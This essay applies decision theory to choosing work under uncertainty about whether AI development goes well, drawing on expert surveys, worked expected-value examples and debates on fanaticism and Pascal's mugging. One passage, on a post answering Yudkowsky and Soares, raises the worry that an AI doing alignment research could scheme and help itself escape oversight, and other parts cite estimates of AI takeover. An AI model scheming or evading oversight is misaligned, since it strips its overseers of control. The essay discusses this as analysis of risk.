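# Acting for a good outcome that may be unlikely: decisions under uncertainty about whether AI development goes well

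## The question, and what forecasters say about how AI will turn out

Artificial intelligence (AI) could turn out very well or very badly for humanity, and the people who study it disagree about which is more likely. Some expect great gains in health and wealth, others expect human extinction, and many consider both real possibilities. People who take the question seriously still have to decide which jobs to take, projects to fund or laws to support before anyone knows the answer. One proposal is to work towards a future in which AI development goes well, even if that future is unlikely or its likelihood is unknown. Whether this makes sense is a question about decisions under uncertainty, which philosophers and economists have long studied in other settings.

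Suppose a forecaster who has thought about AI for years says, when pressed, that there is perhaps a one in five chance that its development goes well. She doesn't trust this number much, since colleagues she respects give much higher and much lower ones. But she has to decide what to work on. She could help design an international agreement to slow AI development, which would be very valuable if governments came to want one and probably worth very little if they never did. Or she could work on defences that would limit the damage if AI development went wrong.

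A scenario is one of the ways the future may go, described closely enough to ask what an action would achieve in it. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, so the forecaster's credence that AI goes well is 20%. For an everyday case, suppose a man with a food stall must decide on Friday night whether to bring ice cream or soup to Saturday's market. The scenarios that matter to him are sun and rain, and his credence in sun is 30%. Ice cream would earn him £400 in sun and £20 in rain, while soup would earn him £100 in sun and £120 in rain. To get the expected value of each choice, he multiplies its result in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds up:

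- Ice cream: 0.3 × £400 + 0.7 × £20 = £134
- Soup: 0.3 × £100 + 0.7 × £120 = £114

Ice cream is the better bet, even though he should expect rain and will probably wish on Saturday that he had brought soup.

The forecaster's decision has the same form, but she is in a worse position because AI development happens only once, while the stallholder has seen hundreds of Saturdays. Her work might also change how likely the good scenario is, whereas his choice of stock has no effect on the weather. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a forecast of a 20 percent chance about whether a particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the outlook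 changes under different policies.

### What "AI goes well" means

Her one in five also depends on what she is counting. "AI goes well" may mean only that humanity survives. It may mean that people also keep control of their future, which rules out a world whose inhabitants live safely under a dictator, or under AI systems, that they can never remove. Or it may mean that the future is close to the best one possible, and a free and prosperous world could still fall far short of that. As long as each standard includes the one before it, the probability can't rise as the standard does, and in practice it falls. (Some people would accept a wonderful future that humans do not control, and for them the standards don't nest so neatly.)

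The blogger Scott Alexander gives probabilities for a similar series of outcomes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, for example AIs that serve a regime with abhorrent values. Together, these estimates imply a 56% chance of avoiding both disasters. He then gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to its own inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it would also look like utopia to people today.

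These steps don't line up perfectly. The utopia figures are about 2100, while the others are about whenever AI passes the point of no return, and wanting to eliminate humanity is not quite the same as doing it. Still, someone could honestly answer either "80%" or "20%" when asked whether AI will go well without changing their beliefs, so two people who give those answers may agree.

Alexander also gives some conditional estimates. If companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives push them, he would raise his estimate of the chance of AIs that want to eliminate humanity from 20% to 50%. He also thinks a really good alignment team (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years to work and plenty of computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, compared with a rushed and mediocre one. These are guesses,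 but the forecaster needs estimates of how far effort would reduce the risk more than she needs another overall figure.

### Surveys of bad outcomes

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

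*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. So the median doubled while the mean hardly moved. The doubling probably overstates the shift in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answers.

The sample also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. The choice of whom to ask can affect the result more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to the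 self-selected audience of an event at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Whether any of these figures deserves trust is a separate question. Critics, including those in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, object to how AI Impacts framed its 2023 question.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a different group over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026 about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030,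 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

Unlike the 10% from AI Impacts, that 10% excludes a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies. The panel also gives substantial probabilities to serious accidents. The median expert gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gives 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

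*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets its bar for a catastrophe between those two, at harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In late 2025, 272 international experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. With business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on that scale within five years. With pragmatic safety measures, that number fell to five, so these experts evidently think ordinary action would make a large difference.

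### Surveys of good outcomes

Researchers have also asked directly whether AI will turn out well. Pew Research Center asked AI experts and American adults between August and October 2024 and published the answers in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares people who work on AI with the public. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 researchers, a small sample, between 1 and 9 October 2026.

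| Source | What respondents expect | Specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, via Portfolio | Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Somewhat or very positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters | 42.0% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* | Favourable long-term impact | 33% | 10% |
| Cybernews, via Playtech | Very or fairly good long-run effect on humanity | 48.5% | not asked |

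These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities that AI will turn out well. An expert who expects a positive effect may be 55% or 95% confident of it, and the table doesn't show which. The 20-year questions also set a low standard, since AI could benefit a country for 20 years and then do something terrible. In the Cybernews poll, 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one.

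The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also describes what a good outcome might contain, based on its panel's answers from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 are forecast to be 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Most forecasts for global life satisfaction stay nearly flat in both cases. Rapid progress brings most of the benefits but also raises the median expert's estimate of catastrophe from 2% to 10%, so the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the outcome is good.

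### Individual estimates

Individuals' estimates vary even more than the survey results. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called a godfather of AI, told the BBC there is a 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and considers that absurdly high, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports from a series of interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about half. The interviewers admit that their sample is unrepresentative.

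*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon, and adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimated 70% within three years. Williams's figure assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so it isn't directly comparable to Irving's. Some warnings give no number. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

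The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports an older exercise with 22 participants. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried experts put it at 20%.

The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a more moderate case for hope. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the post's writer reads as putting the chance of an AI takeover above 98%. The writer thinks developers may only need AI systems that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take about a year. Those systems could build slightly more capable successors that follow instructions on harder tasks, and so on, so no generation would have to align something vastly smarter than itself.

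Much depends on the first step. A commenter objects that it assumes the problem is already solved, because people would struggle to tell whether an AI's alignment work was sound or was helping it escape oversight. The writer replies that the first system need not be much smarter than its overseers, but concedes that it might learn to scheme. The post concludes, more modestly than its title suggests, that the book's arguments are consistent with any probability of takeover from 10% to 90%.

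Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are separate from forecasts of how it will turn out, although people often quote them together. Portfolio reports that researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job), and a median date of 2050 if so. Someone who expects it in 2030 can be more optimistic about the outcome than someone who expects it in 2080. Timing still affects the outcome, because an early date leaves less time to prepare.

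Estimates of how AI will turn out don't settle what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Alexander gives only a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in time, but he still supports campaigning for a pause. Similarly, *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a future that it does not predict.

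The argument for aiming at the good scenario is that the forecaster should put her effort where it can make a difference. If her work would achieve a great deal in the one future in five where AI can go well, and almost nothing in the other four, she should aim her work at that one even though she doesn't expect it.

The objection is that she will probably live in one of the other four, where a plan made for the fifth may leave her with nothing useful to do. She may also have chosen that plan mainly because it is nicer to think about.

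## Comparing actions scenario by scenario: the case for aiming at the good one

The stallholder could compare his total takings, because everything he earned on Saturday came from what he brought to the market. Much of what happens with AI will happen whatever the forecaster does, so she has to compare what her work would change. The rest of the calculation is the same as his:

Worth of an action = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × difference the action makes in it)

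The difference is the gap between how well things go in that scenario if she acts and how well they go if she doesn't.

An unlikely scenario can dominate this sum. A scenario with a 5% chance counts as much as one with a 95% chance if the action achieves 19 times as much in it. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introductory article on utilitarian ethics, compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity will very probably save nobody, but it saves ten people in expectation. A scenario in which the forecaster's work would change nothing adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is.

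### A worked example

Suppose the forecaster divides the future by whether governments will be willing to cooperate on slowing AI development. The favourable scenario is the one where they are willing, since an agreement then has a chance. She could join a programme that works for cooperation, one that prepares for its absence, or one that does some of both. The invented figures below show how many percentage points each programme would add to the chance that AI goes well. They are for whole programmes with large staffs, because one person could hardly move that chance by ten points.

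| Option | Gain if governments will cooperate | Gain if they will not |
|---|---|---|
| A: work for cooperation | 10 | 0 |
| B: prepare for its absence | 1 | 2 |
| C: do some of both | 6 | 1.5 |

If *p* is her credence that governments will cooperate, the options are worth:

- A: 10*p*
- B: *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*
- C: 6*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 4.5*p*

At a credence of 20%, A adds 2 percentage points, B adds 1.8 and C adds 2.4. So C is the best choice, and A still beats B even though there is an 80% chance that A achieves nothing.

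She can also calculate the break-even probabilities, at which two options have the same expected value. B and C are equal when 2 − *p* = 1.5 + 4.5*p*, which gives a *p* of about 9%. C and A are equal when 1.5 + 4.5*p* = 10*p*, which gives about 27%. B is therefore best below 9%, C from 9% to 27%, and A above 27%. If she believes the table, she should work full time for cooperation even if she is 70% sure that governments will never cooperate, since *p* is then 30%.

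This means she doesn't have to decide whether the chance is 12% or 22%, since C is best at both. Mistakes near a break-even point also do little harm. At 25%, choosing A over C loses only about an eighth of a percentage point. A large mistake can lose much more. If the true chance is 5%, A adds half a point, when B would have added almost two.

The gains matter as much as the probability, and she probably knows less about them. If A would add 7 points under cooperation instead of the 10 she assumed, and the other figures stay the same, the break-even probability between C and A rises from 27% to 60%. People who love a project tend to overestimate what it would achieve under the right conditions, and few of them find out because those conditions usually don't occur. Anyone who argues for aiming at an unlikely scenario should therefore defend the size of the gain as carefully as the odds.

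### Betting on a condition and steering towards an outcome

In the table, the willingness of governments is something the forecaster can't change. She is betting on it, just as a hiker who packs an umbrella is betting on rain. The umbrella is useful if it rains and extra weight if it doesn't, but it has no effect on the weather. A hiker who moves the walk to a drier day is steering, because she lowers her chance of getting rained on.

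Aiming at a good scenario usually involves both steering and betting. Option A steers towards AI going well, because it raises the chance of that outcome, and it is also a bet on governments being willing to cooperate. Suppose that without any of these programmes AI has a 60% chance of going well if governments are willing and a 10% chance if they aren't. With a 20% chance that they are willing, the overall chance is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which is the forecaster's original one in five. Option A raises the 60% to 70%, which raises the overall chance to 22%.

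But a campaign for cooperation might also make governments more willing to cooperate. Suppose A raises the chance that they are willing from 20% to 22%. The overall chance that AI goes well is then 0.22 × 70% + 0.78 × 10% = 23.2%, so A adds 3.2 points instead of the 2 in the table. If C, with half its staff on the same campaign, raises the chance that governments are willing to 21%, it adds 2.9 points. A now adds more than C, even though the chance of cooperation before either action is still 20%.

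So before she uses the simple formula, she should ask whether her action would change the probabilities. If it would, she has to work out the expected result with the action, using the new probabilities, and subtract the expected result without it.

A person can overestimate or underestimate how much she can influence an outcome. Whether alignment is technically easy is mostly a fact about the world that campaigning can't change, so a plan that relies on easy alignment is a bet. Whether governments sign an agreement depends on people, some of whom she might persuade. She will undervalue political work if she treats both as fixed, and she may spend years trying to change something she can't if she treats both as open to influence.

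Survival-weighted planning is an example of pure betting. It means judging a personal choice by how it turns out in the futures where the planner is still alive to care. Suppose an investor owns £10,000 of shares in an AI company. She gives a 70% chance that the company succeeds, its shares rise fivefold, and its AI then kills everyone before she can spend the money. She gives a 27% chance that the company fails and the shares become worthless, and a 3% chance that it succeeds and everyone lives. The expected price of her shares is £36,500, which looks like an excellent reason to keep them. But in the futures where she survives, the shares are worth £50,000 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, or £5,000 on average. She should sell. (For a similar reason, prediction markets reveal little about the chance of human extinction, since nobody who bets on it can collect.)

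The same reasoning applies to long projects. After the Manhattan Project, the physicist Richard Feynman sat in a New York restaurant, thought about how much of the city an atomic bomb would flatten, and concluded that people building bridges were crazy. Decades later he was glad they had gone ahead. The bridge builders had a good case even if Feynman was right to think war likely, because a bridge is useful only if the city survives, and then people will need it.

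The planner can't use survival-weighting to decide how much to give up now for later. A 30% chance of survival multiplies the value of both a pension and a fruit tree that takes ten years to bear by 0.3, so it doesn't affect which she should prefer, but a holiday this summer keeps its full value. Someone with a gloomy forecast can reasonably save less than her neighbours and still think hard about where to put her savings.

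### Playing to your outs

Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), borrows a way of thinking about long odds from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far enough behind should work out which cards could still win her the game and play so that she is ready if one of them comes. Those cards are her outs, and the term extends to any remaining route to success. She will be tempted to limit her losses and take whatever small gains she can, but from that position this almost always fails.

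Suppose a player will lose unless she draws one of two winning cards from the 30 left in her deck. If she survives for one more draw, her chance of winning is 2 in 30, or 6.7%. If she survives for two draws, she loses only if both miss, which has a probability of 28/30 × 27/29, so her chance of winning is 13.1%.

Now suppose she could stake everything on an attack this turn, with a 10% chance of winning. That is a better chance than one draw gives her, but worse than two. So a defensive move that wins nothing by itself can be her best route to winning, because it gives her time for two draws. The defence doesn't have to be very reliable. If she is sure of the first draw but her defence might collapse before the second, defending is better than attacking as long as the defence holds at least slightly more than half the time.

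Ladish applies this to AI by suggesting that people look for, among other things, governance strategies that might give them more time and reduce the pressure to race. An agreement to slow development could be valuable even if nobody yet knows how to align a very capable AI, since it would give researchers more chances to find out. But extra time can have a downside. In Magic the opponent draws cards too, and if only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones can use the time to catch up.

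Comparing AI to a card game has another problem. A card player can ignore the margin of a loss because a narrow loss and a crushing one count the same, but bad futures with AI differ enormously in how bad they are. If option B would also save a billion lives in a disaster that A would do nothing about, that benefit wouldn't appear in the running table, which includes only the chance that AI goes well. Someone who cares how bad the bad futures are should add that to the table before deciding.

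Ladish thinks that playing to your outs may mean spending most of the time looking for them, for example by searching for alignment strategies that could work or for very talented researchers. He says he is not recommending faith in one clever scheme. Yudkowsky worries that people who plan around unlikely successes lose touch with reality, and commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* object that people working on AI, unlike card players, don't know what their outs are.

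Ladish also expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others probably won't all go right. Suppose success needs a technical solution, an agreement between governments and compliance by companies, and each has an independent 30% chance. The chance of getting all three is 2.7%. If the forecaster's programme raises the chance of an agreement from 30% to 40%, the overall chance rises to 3.6%. The overall gain is only 0.9 percentage points because the other two pieces are both in place only 9% of the time. The programme may still be the best thing she can do, but she should use 0.9 points rather than ten when she compares it with other projects.

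### Log odds, and how hard to try when prospects are poor

Ladish was replying to a post in which Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should try to maximise its log odds of survival. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit, but how much that bit raises the chance of success depends heavily on the starting odds.

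| Chance before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Ladish reads Yudkowsky's proposal as partly about motivation. Someone who thinks survival is extremely unlikely could double the chance and still see it round to 0%, which is discouraging. On the log odds scale, the same doubling shows up as clear progress. This seems a sensible way to measure progress when success looks far off.

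Counting bits is a worse guide to how much to sacrifice. If AI going well would save everyone alive, the expected number of people saved is proportional to the probability that it goes well, so a bit gained at 50% saves 17 times as many people in expectation as a bit gained at 1%. The ratio is even larger for small changes, because the gain in probability from a small, fixed improvement in log odds is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a chance of 50% and about 0.01 at a chance of 1%. So if a year of the forecaster's work adds the same fraction of a bit whatever the starting chance, that year is worth about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

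If a year of work always improves the chance of a good outcome by the same fraction of a bit, very poor prospects are a reason to sacrifice somewhat less and save some energy in case the prospects improve, though people often assume that worse prospects call for more sacrifice. A forecaster who exhausts herself while the chance is 1% won't be much use if an unexpected breakthrough raises it to 30%.

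The assumption may be false, though. When few people work on a problem, the easiest improvements are often still available, so a year of work might add several times more to the log odds than it would in a crowded field. The forecaster has to judge that from the state of the field, not from the shape of the curve. At one in five, she is far from the flat end of the curve anyway, and doubling the odds there raises the probability almost as much as doubling them at even chances.

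Log odds can also mislead when comparing actions across scenarios. In the running example, A raises the chance that AI goes well from 60% to 70% if governments are willing, a gain of 0.64 bits, and does nothing otherwise. With a 20% chance that governments are willing, A's average gain is 0.13 bits. B's is 0.25 bits, because going from 10% to 12% in the bad scenario counts for a lot on this scale. B therefore looks nearly twice as good as A, although A raises the overall probability by more. The forecaster should average the probabilities across scenarios before any conversion to log odds.

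### The chance that one person makes the difference

Option A as a whole raises the chance that AI goes well by 2 percentage points. If 1,000 people contribute equally to it, each adds 0.002 points, which is a 1 in 50,000 chance of making the difference between AI going well and going badly. Some people think this chance is too small to build a career on, and compare the argument for doing so to a trick known as Pascal's mugging.

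*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tells a version of the story in which a mugger asks Pascal to buy a pint. He says the £2 might decide whether a vaccine that would stop a plague gets made. Pascal gives a one in a billion chance to part of this story and one in a million to the claim that his £2 would make the difference, so the combined chance is one in a million billion. The mugger then points out that if the plague doesn't kill everyone, humanity could live on Earth for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time, which is a billion billion years of life. Multiplying that by Pascal's credence gives an expected 1,000 years of life for £2. If Pascal maximises expected value, he should pay, and so should anyone who hears a stranger tell a story with big enough numbers.

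Whether work on AI risk is a mugging depends on the chance that the person's own contribution changes the outcome. The common defence that it can't be a mugging because disaster is likely therefore fails. Suppose a stranger offers to prevent a nuclear war in exchange for the forecaster's wallet. Even if she thinks war is as likely as not, she should keep her wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't prevent it. For the same reason, someone who works on AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% isn't automatically falling for a mugging, since she might have a real chance of affecting that risk.

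The forecaster also has to subtract the chance that she makes things worse. People who work on AI safety disagree about which projects help, and many think some respected ones do harm. If she has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 60,000 chance of causing one, the net figure is 1 in 300,000. With chances this small, a modest error in estimating the harm could make the net figure negative.

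Still, people often act on chances of this size, and we don't usually think they have fallen for a trick. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 hours of flight, and aircraft can fly on the remaining engine, so fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. An asteroid wider than ten kilometres hits the Earth about once in 150 million years, or less than one chance in a million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers watch for them.

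*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies to a similar argument about seatbelts and cycle helmets from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. It accepts that wearing them is reasonable, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. This seems right. A seatbelt takes a few seconds to put on, and someone who wears one on every journey is reducing a lifetime risk much higher than one in a million. Devoting a career to something is a much larger sacrifice. So the safety examples show that a one in a million chance isn't too small to count, but they don't show how large a sacrifice it can justify.

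They also differ from the forecaster's case in how much anyone knows. Airlines have records of engine failures going back decades. Her 1 in 50,000 comes from dividing one guess by another, and it could be wrong by a factor of 100. Nothing supports the mugger's numbers, and this may be most of what people object to in his offer. On this view, the right response to a claim of huge impact is to believe it less the less evidence it has, and then use the reduced number as usual. The forecaster can do this with her own estimate. If she cuts it from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in a million and the work still looks better than her alternatives, the uncertainty of her original number is a much weaker objection.

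### Tiny chances of vast value

Some philosophers think that no chance is too small to count, as long as enough is at stake. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability above zero and any amount of value, there is some larger finite amount that is better to have at that probability than the smaller amount is to have for certain. He starts with a donor who can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which would save one life for certain, or to research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The research will almost certainly come to nothing, but in theory it could lead to infinitely many blissful lives. It therefore has the higher expected value, even if its chance of success is one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

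Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, which argues against fanaticism, gives a finite version. A malaria charity would save 1,000 lives for certain, while speculative research has a one in a billion billion chance of producing a billion billion billion happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, a million times more than the charity, but few people would feel comfortable letting 1,000 people die for it.

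Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is very counterintuitive. But he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust, and cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the false positive rate is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million. His main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. For example, someone who rejects it must turn down trades that look obviously good, and whether they should choose one charity over another may depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

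Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to find a comfortable position. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the years by ten and barely reduces her chance of getting them. After about 700 swaps, her chance has fallen to a half. After 50,000, it is below one in a billion trillion, and she dies that night.

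Beckstead and Thomas think all three possible responses to this are hard to accept. She could approve of the final ticket, which they call recklessness and is almost the same as fanaticism. She could say that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large, which they call timidity. Or she could deny that a series of improvements has to end somewhere better than it began.

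Timidity can lead to a conclusion that is hard to accept, though it looks sensible at first. The most natural reason for refusing a swap is that value has an upper limit and the prize is already close to it. But then the value of helping people here could depend on how much good already exists elsewhere in the universe. If enough wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible.

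Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes end up, needlessly and with high probability, poor and close to death. He would treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, and so would give the mugger nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that the simple version of this rule has a problem, because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is also a tiny chance of each of the countless exact ways those years might go. If she ignores every outcome below the threshold, she may ignore all of them. They construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ignores only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to some small total probability, except to break ties. They think this version still leads to an extreme form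 of timidity.

Most of this dispute doesn't affect the choice between A, B and C. A 20% chance that governments will cooperate is far above any threshold that Monton's approach would need to stop the mugger, and someone can reject every swap after the first thousand and still accept a 20% chance of something very good. So it is a mistake to dismiss the argument for aiming at a modestly unlikely scenario as Pascal's mugging.

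It is harder to say whether her own contribution is too small to count, since it may be 1 in 50,000 or much less. The answer depends largely on what she wants to ignore. If she ignores unlikely outcomes, her contribution still counts in full, because it moves the chance that AI goes well from 20% to 20.002%, and neither AI going well nor AI going badly is unlikely. If she ignores small changes in probability, her contribution counts for nothing, and so does everyone else's, although together they add two percentage points.

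Ignoring small chances also leads to a strange result. Suppose she disregards anything with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, and holds a gamble with 1,001 equally likely results, each paying a large sum of money. In every round, each result goes up by £1, and one result, a different one each time, loses £1,001. She welcomes every round because she counts the £1 gain and ignores the loss, which has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of affecting her. After 1,001 rounds, each result has gained £1,001 and lost £1,001, so she is back where she started, even though she considered every round an improvement.

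In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a position between the two camps. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. On that view, two reasonable people could agree about every number in the forecaster's calculation and still disagree about whether she should act on it.

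How much this should concern her depends on how small her chance is. If she has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, she saves 160,000 of them in expectation, and at 1 in a million she saves 8,000. Both figures compare well with most careers, even without counting people not yet born. At one in a trillion, she saves less than a hundredth of a life. The work would then look worthwhile only if she also counted the enormous number of people who might live in the future, which is the kind of reasoning the mugger uses.

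## The mistake of ignoring the bad scenarios

The case for aiming at an unlikely scenario depends on what happens in all the others. In the running table, working for cooperation (option A) adds 10 percentage points to the chance that AI goes well if governments will cooperate, and zero if they won't. Someone who thinks only about the favourable scenario has no reason to check the zero, and may not notice that it should be a negative number.

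Yudkowsky made this objection in the post that Ladish was answering, which appeared on 1 April 2022. The post announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the alignment organisation he co-founded, had adopted a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". By dignity he meant improving humanity's log odds of survival, so he wasn't telling anyone to give up. Some readers took the post as a joke because of the date. It ends with an imaginary reader asking hopefully whether it is one, and Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then tells the reader to work out what is true. Although the title was a joke, he meant the argument, and Ladish reports that he had said nearly all of it on other days, including in conversations in late 2021.

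Another imaginary reader in the post has a clever scheme for saving the world. He has heard good arguments that the scheme is almost certainly doomed, but he thinks he may as well act as if they are wrong, because if they are right everyone will die anyway. When Yudkowsky objects, the reader replies that all the expected value lies in the possible worlds where his scheme works. Yudkowsky calls an assumption like this a "comfortable improbability", an unlikely claim that someone adopts because the likely alternative is unpleasant.

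### What the schemer leaves out

The schemer uses the forecaster's formula but enters a zero for every scenario where his scheme fails. If the zeros are right, he loses nothing by ignoring those scenarios. For them to be right, his scheme must do no harm in those scenarios, and nothing else he could do would help in them. The second condition fails for the forecaster, because option B, preparing for the absence of cooperation, adds 2 points when governments refuse.

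A more careful planner can make a milder version of the same mistake. *When you plan according to your AI timelines* starts with someone who is choosing which future to plan for and leans towards the typical future in which alignment succeeds. This person thinks that in more than 80% of the successful futures, somebody will have secured at least five extra years for the work, so planning for success means planning for a longer wait. A commenter objects that this puts the most weight on the futures that need the least help.

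Suppose the forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, middling or hard, and that AI has a 95%, 50% or 5% chance of going well, respectively. She could divide her attention among the three cases in proportion to their chances of success. Or she could follow the commenter and divide it according to how much her work could change those chances, using the *p*(1 − *p*) rule for small improvements in log odds.

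| Alignment is | Chance AI goes well | Share of attention, counting only successes | Share of attention, counting what work could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 63% | 14% |
| Middling | 50% | 33% | 72% |
| Hard | 5% | 3% | 14% |

Someone who considers only the outcomes where AI goes well will spend most of her time preparing for a world that would probably be fine without her. She will nearly ignore the hard case, where her work could do as much good as in the easy one. So even someone who cares only about success shouldn't plan as if it were assured.

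### What surviving worlds look like

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the schemer has the wrong picture of the worlds where humanity survives. In those worlds, Yudkowsky thinks, people kept planning for the bad situation they were really in until something unexpected made it easier, and they then had the resources and good sense to use their luck. Lucky surprises happen, but the particular one somebody has been counting on is much less likely.

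Part of this is logic, because a particular surprise can't be more likely than at least one surprise of any kind. Suppose ten different surprises could each make success possible, each has a 1% chance, and no two can happen together. A scheme that needs one particular surprise has a 1% chance of being useful, while skills and institutions that would help with any of them have a 10% chance. The scheme is the better choice only if, when useful, it would achieve more than ten times as much as those skills and institutions would.

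The rest is an empirical claim, and Yudkowsky doesn't give much evidence for it. To test it, someone would have to look at groups that faced terrible odds and compare those that planned for the likely case with those that bet on one rescue. The comparison would have to include the groups that failed, since many of the survivors would be groups that bet on a rescue and got lucky.

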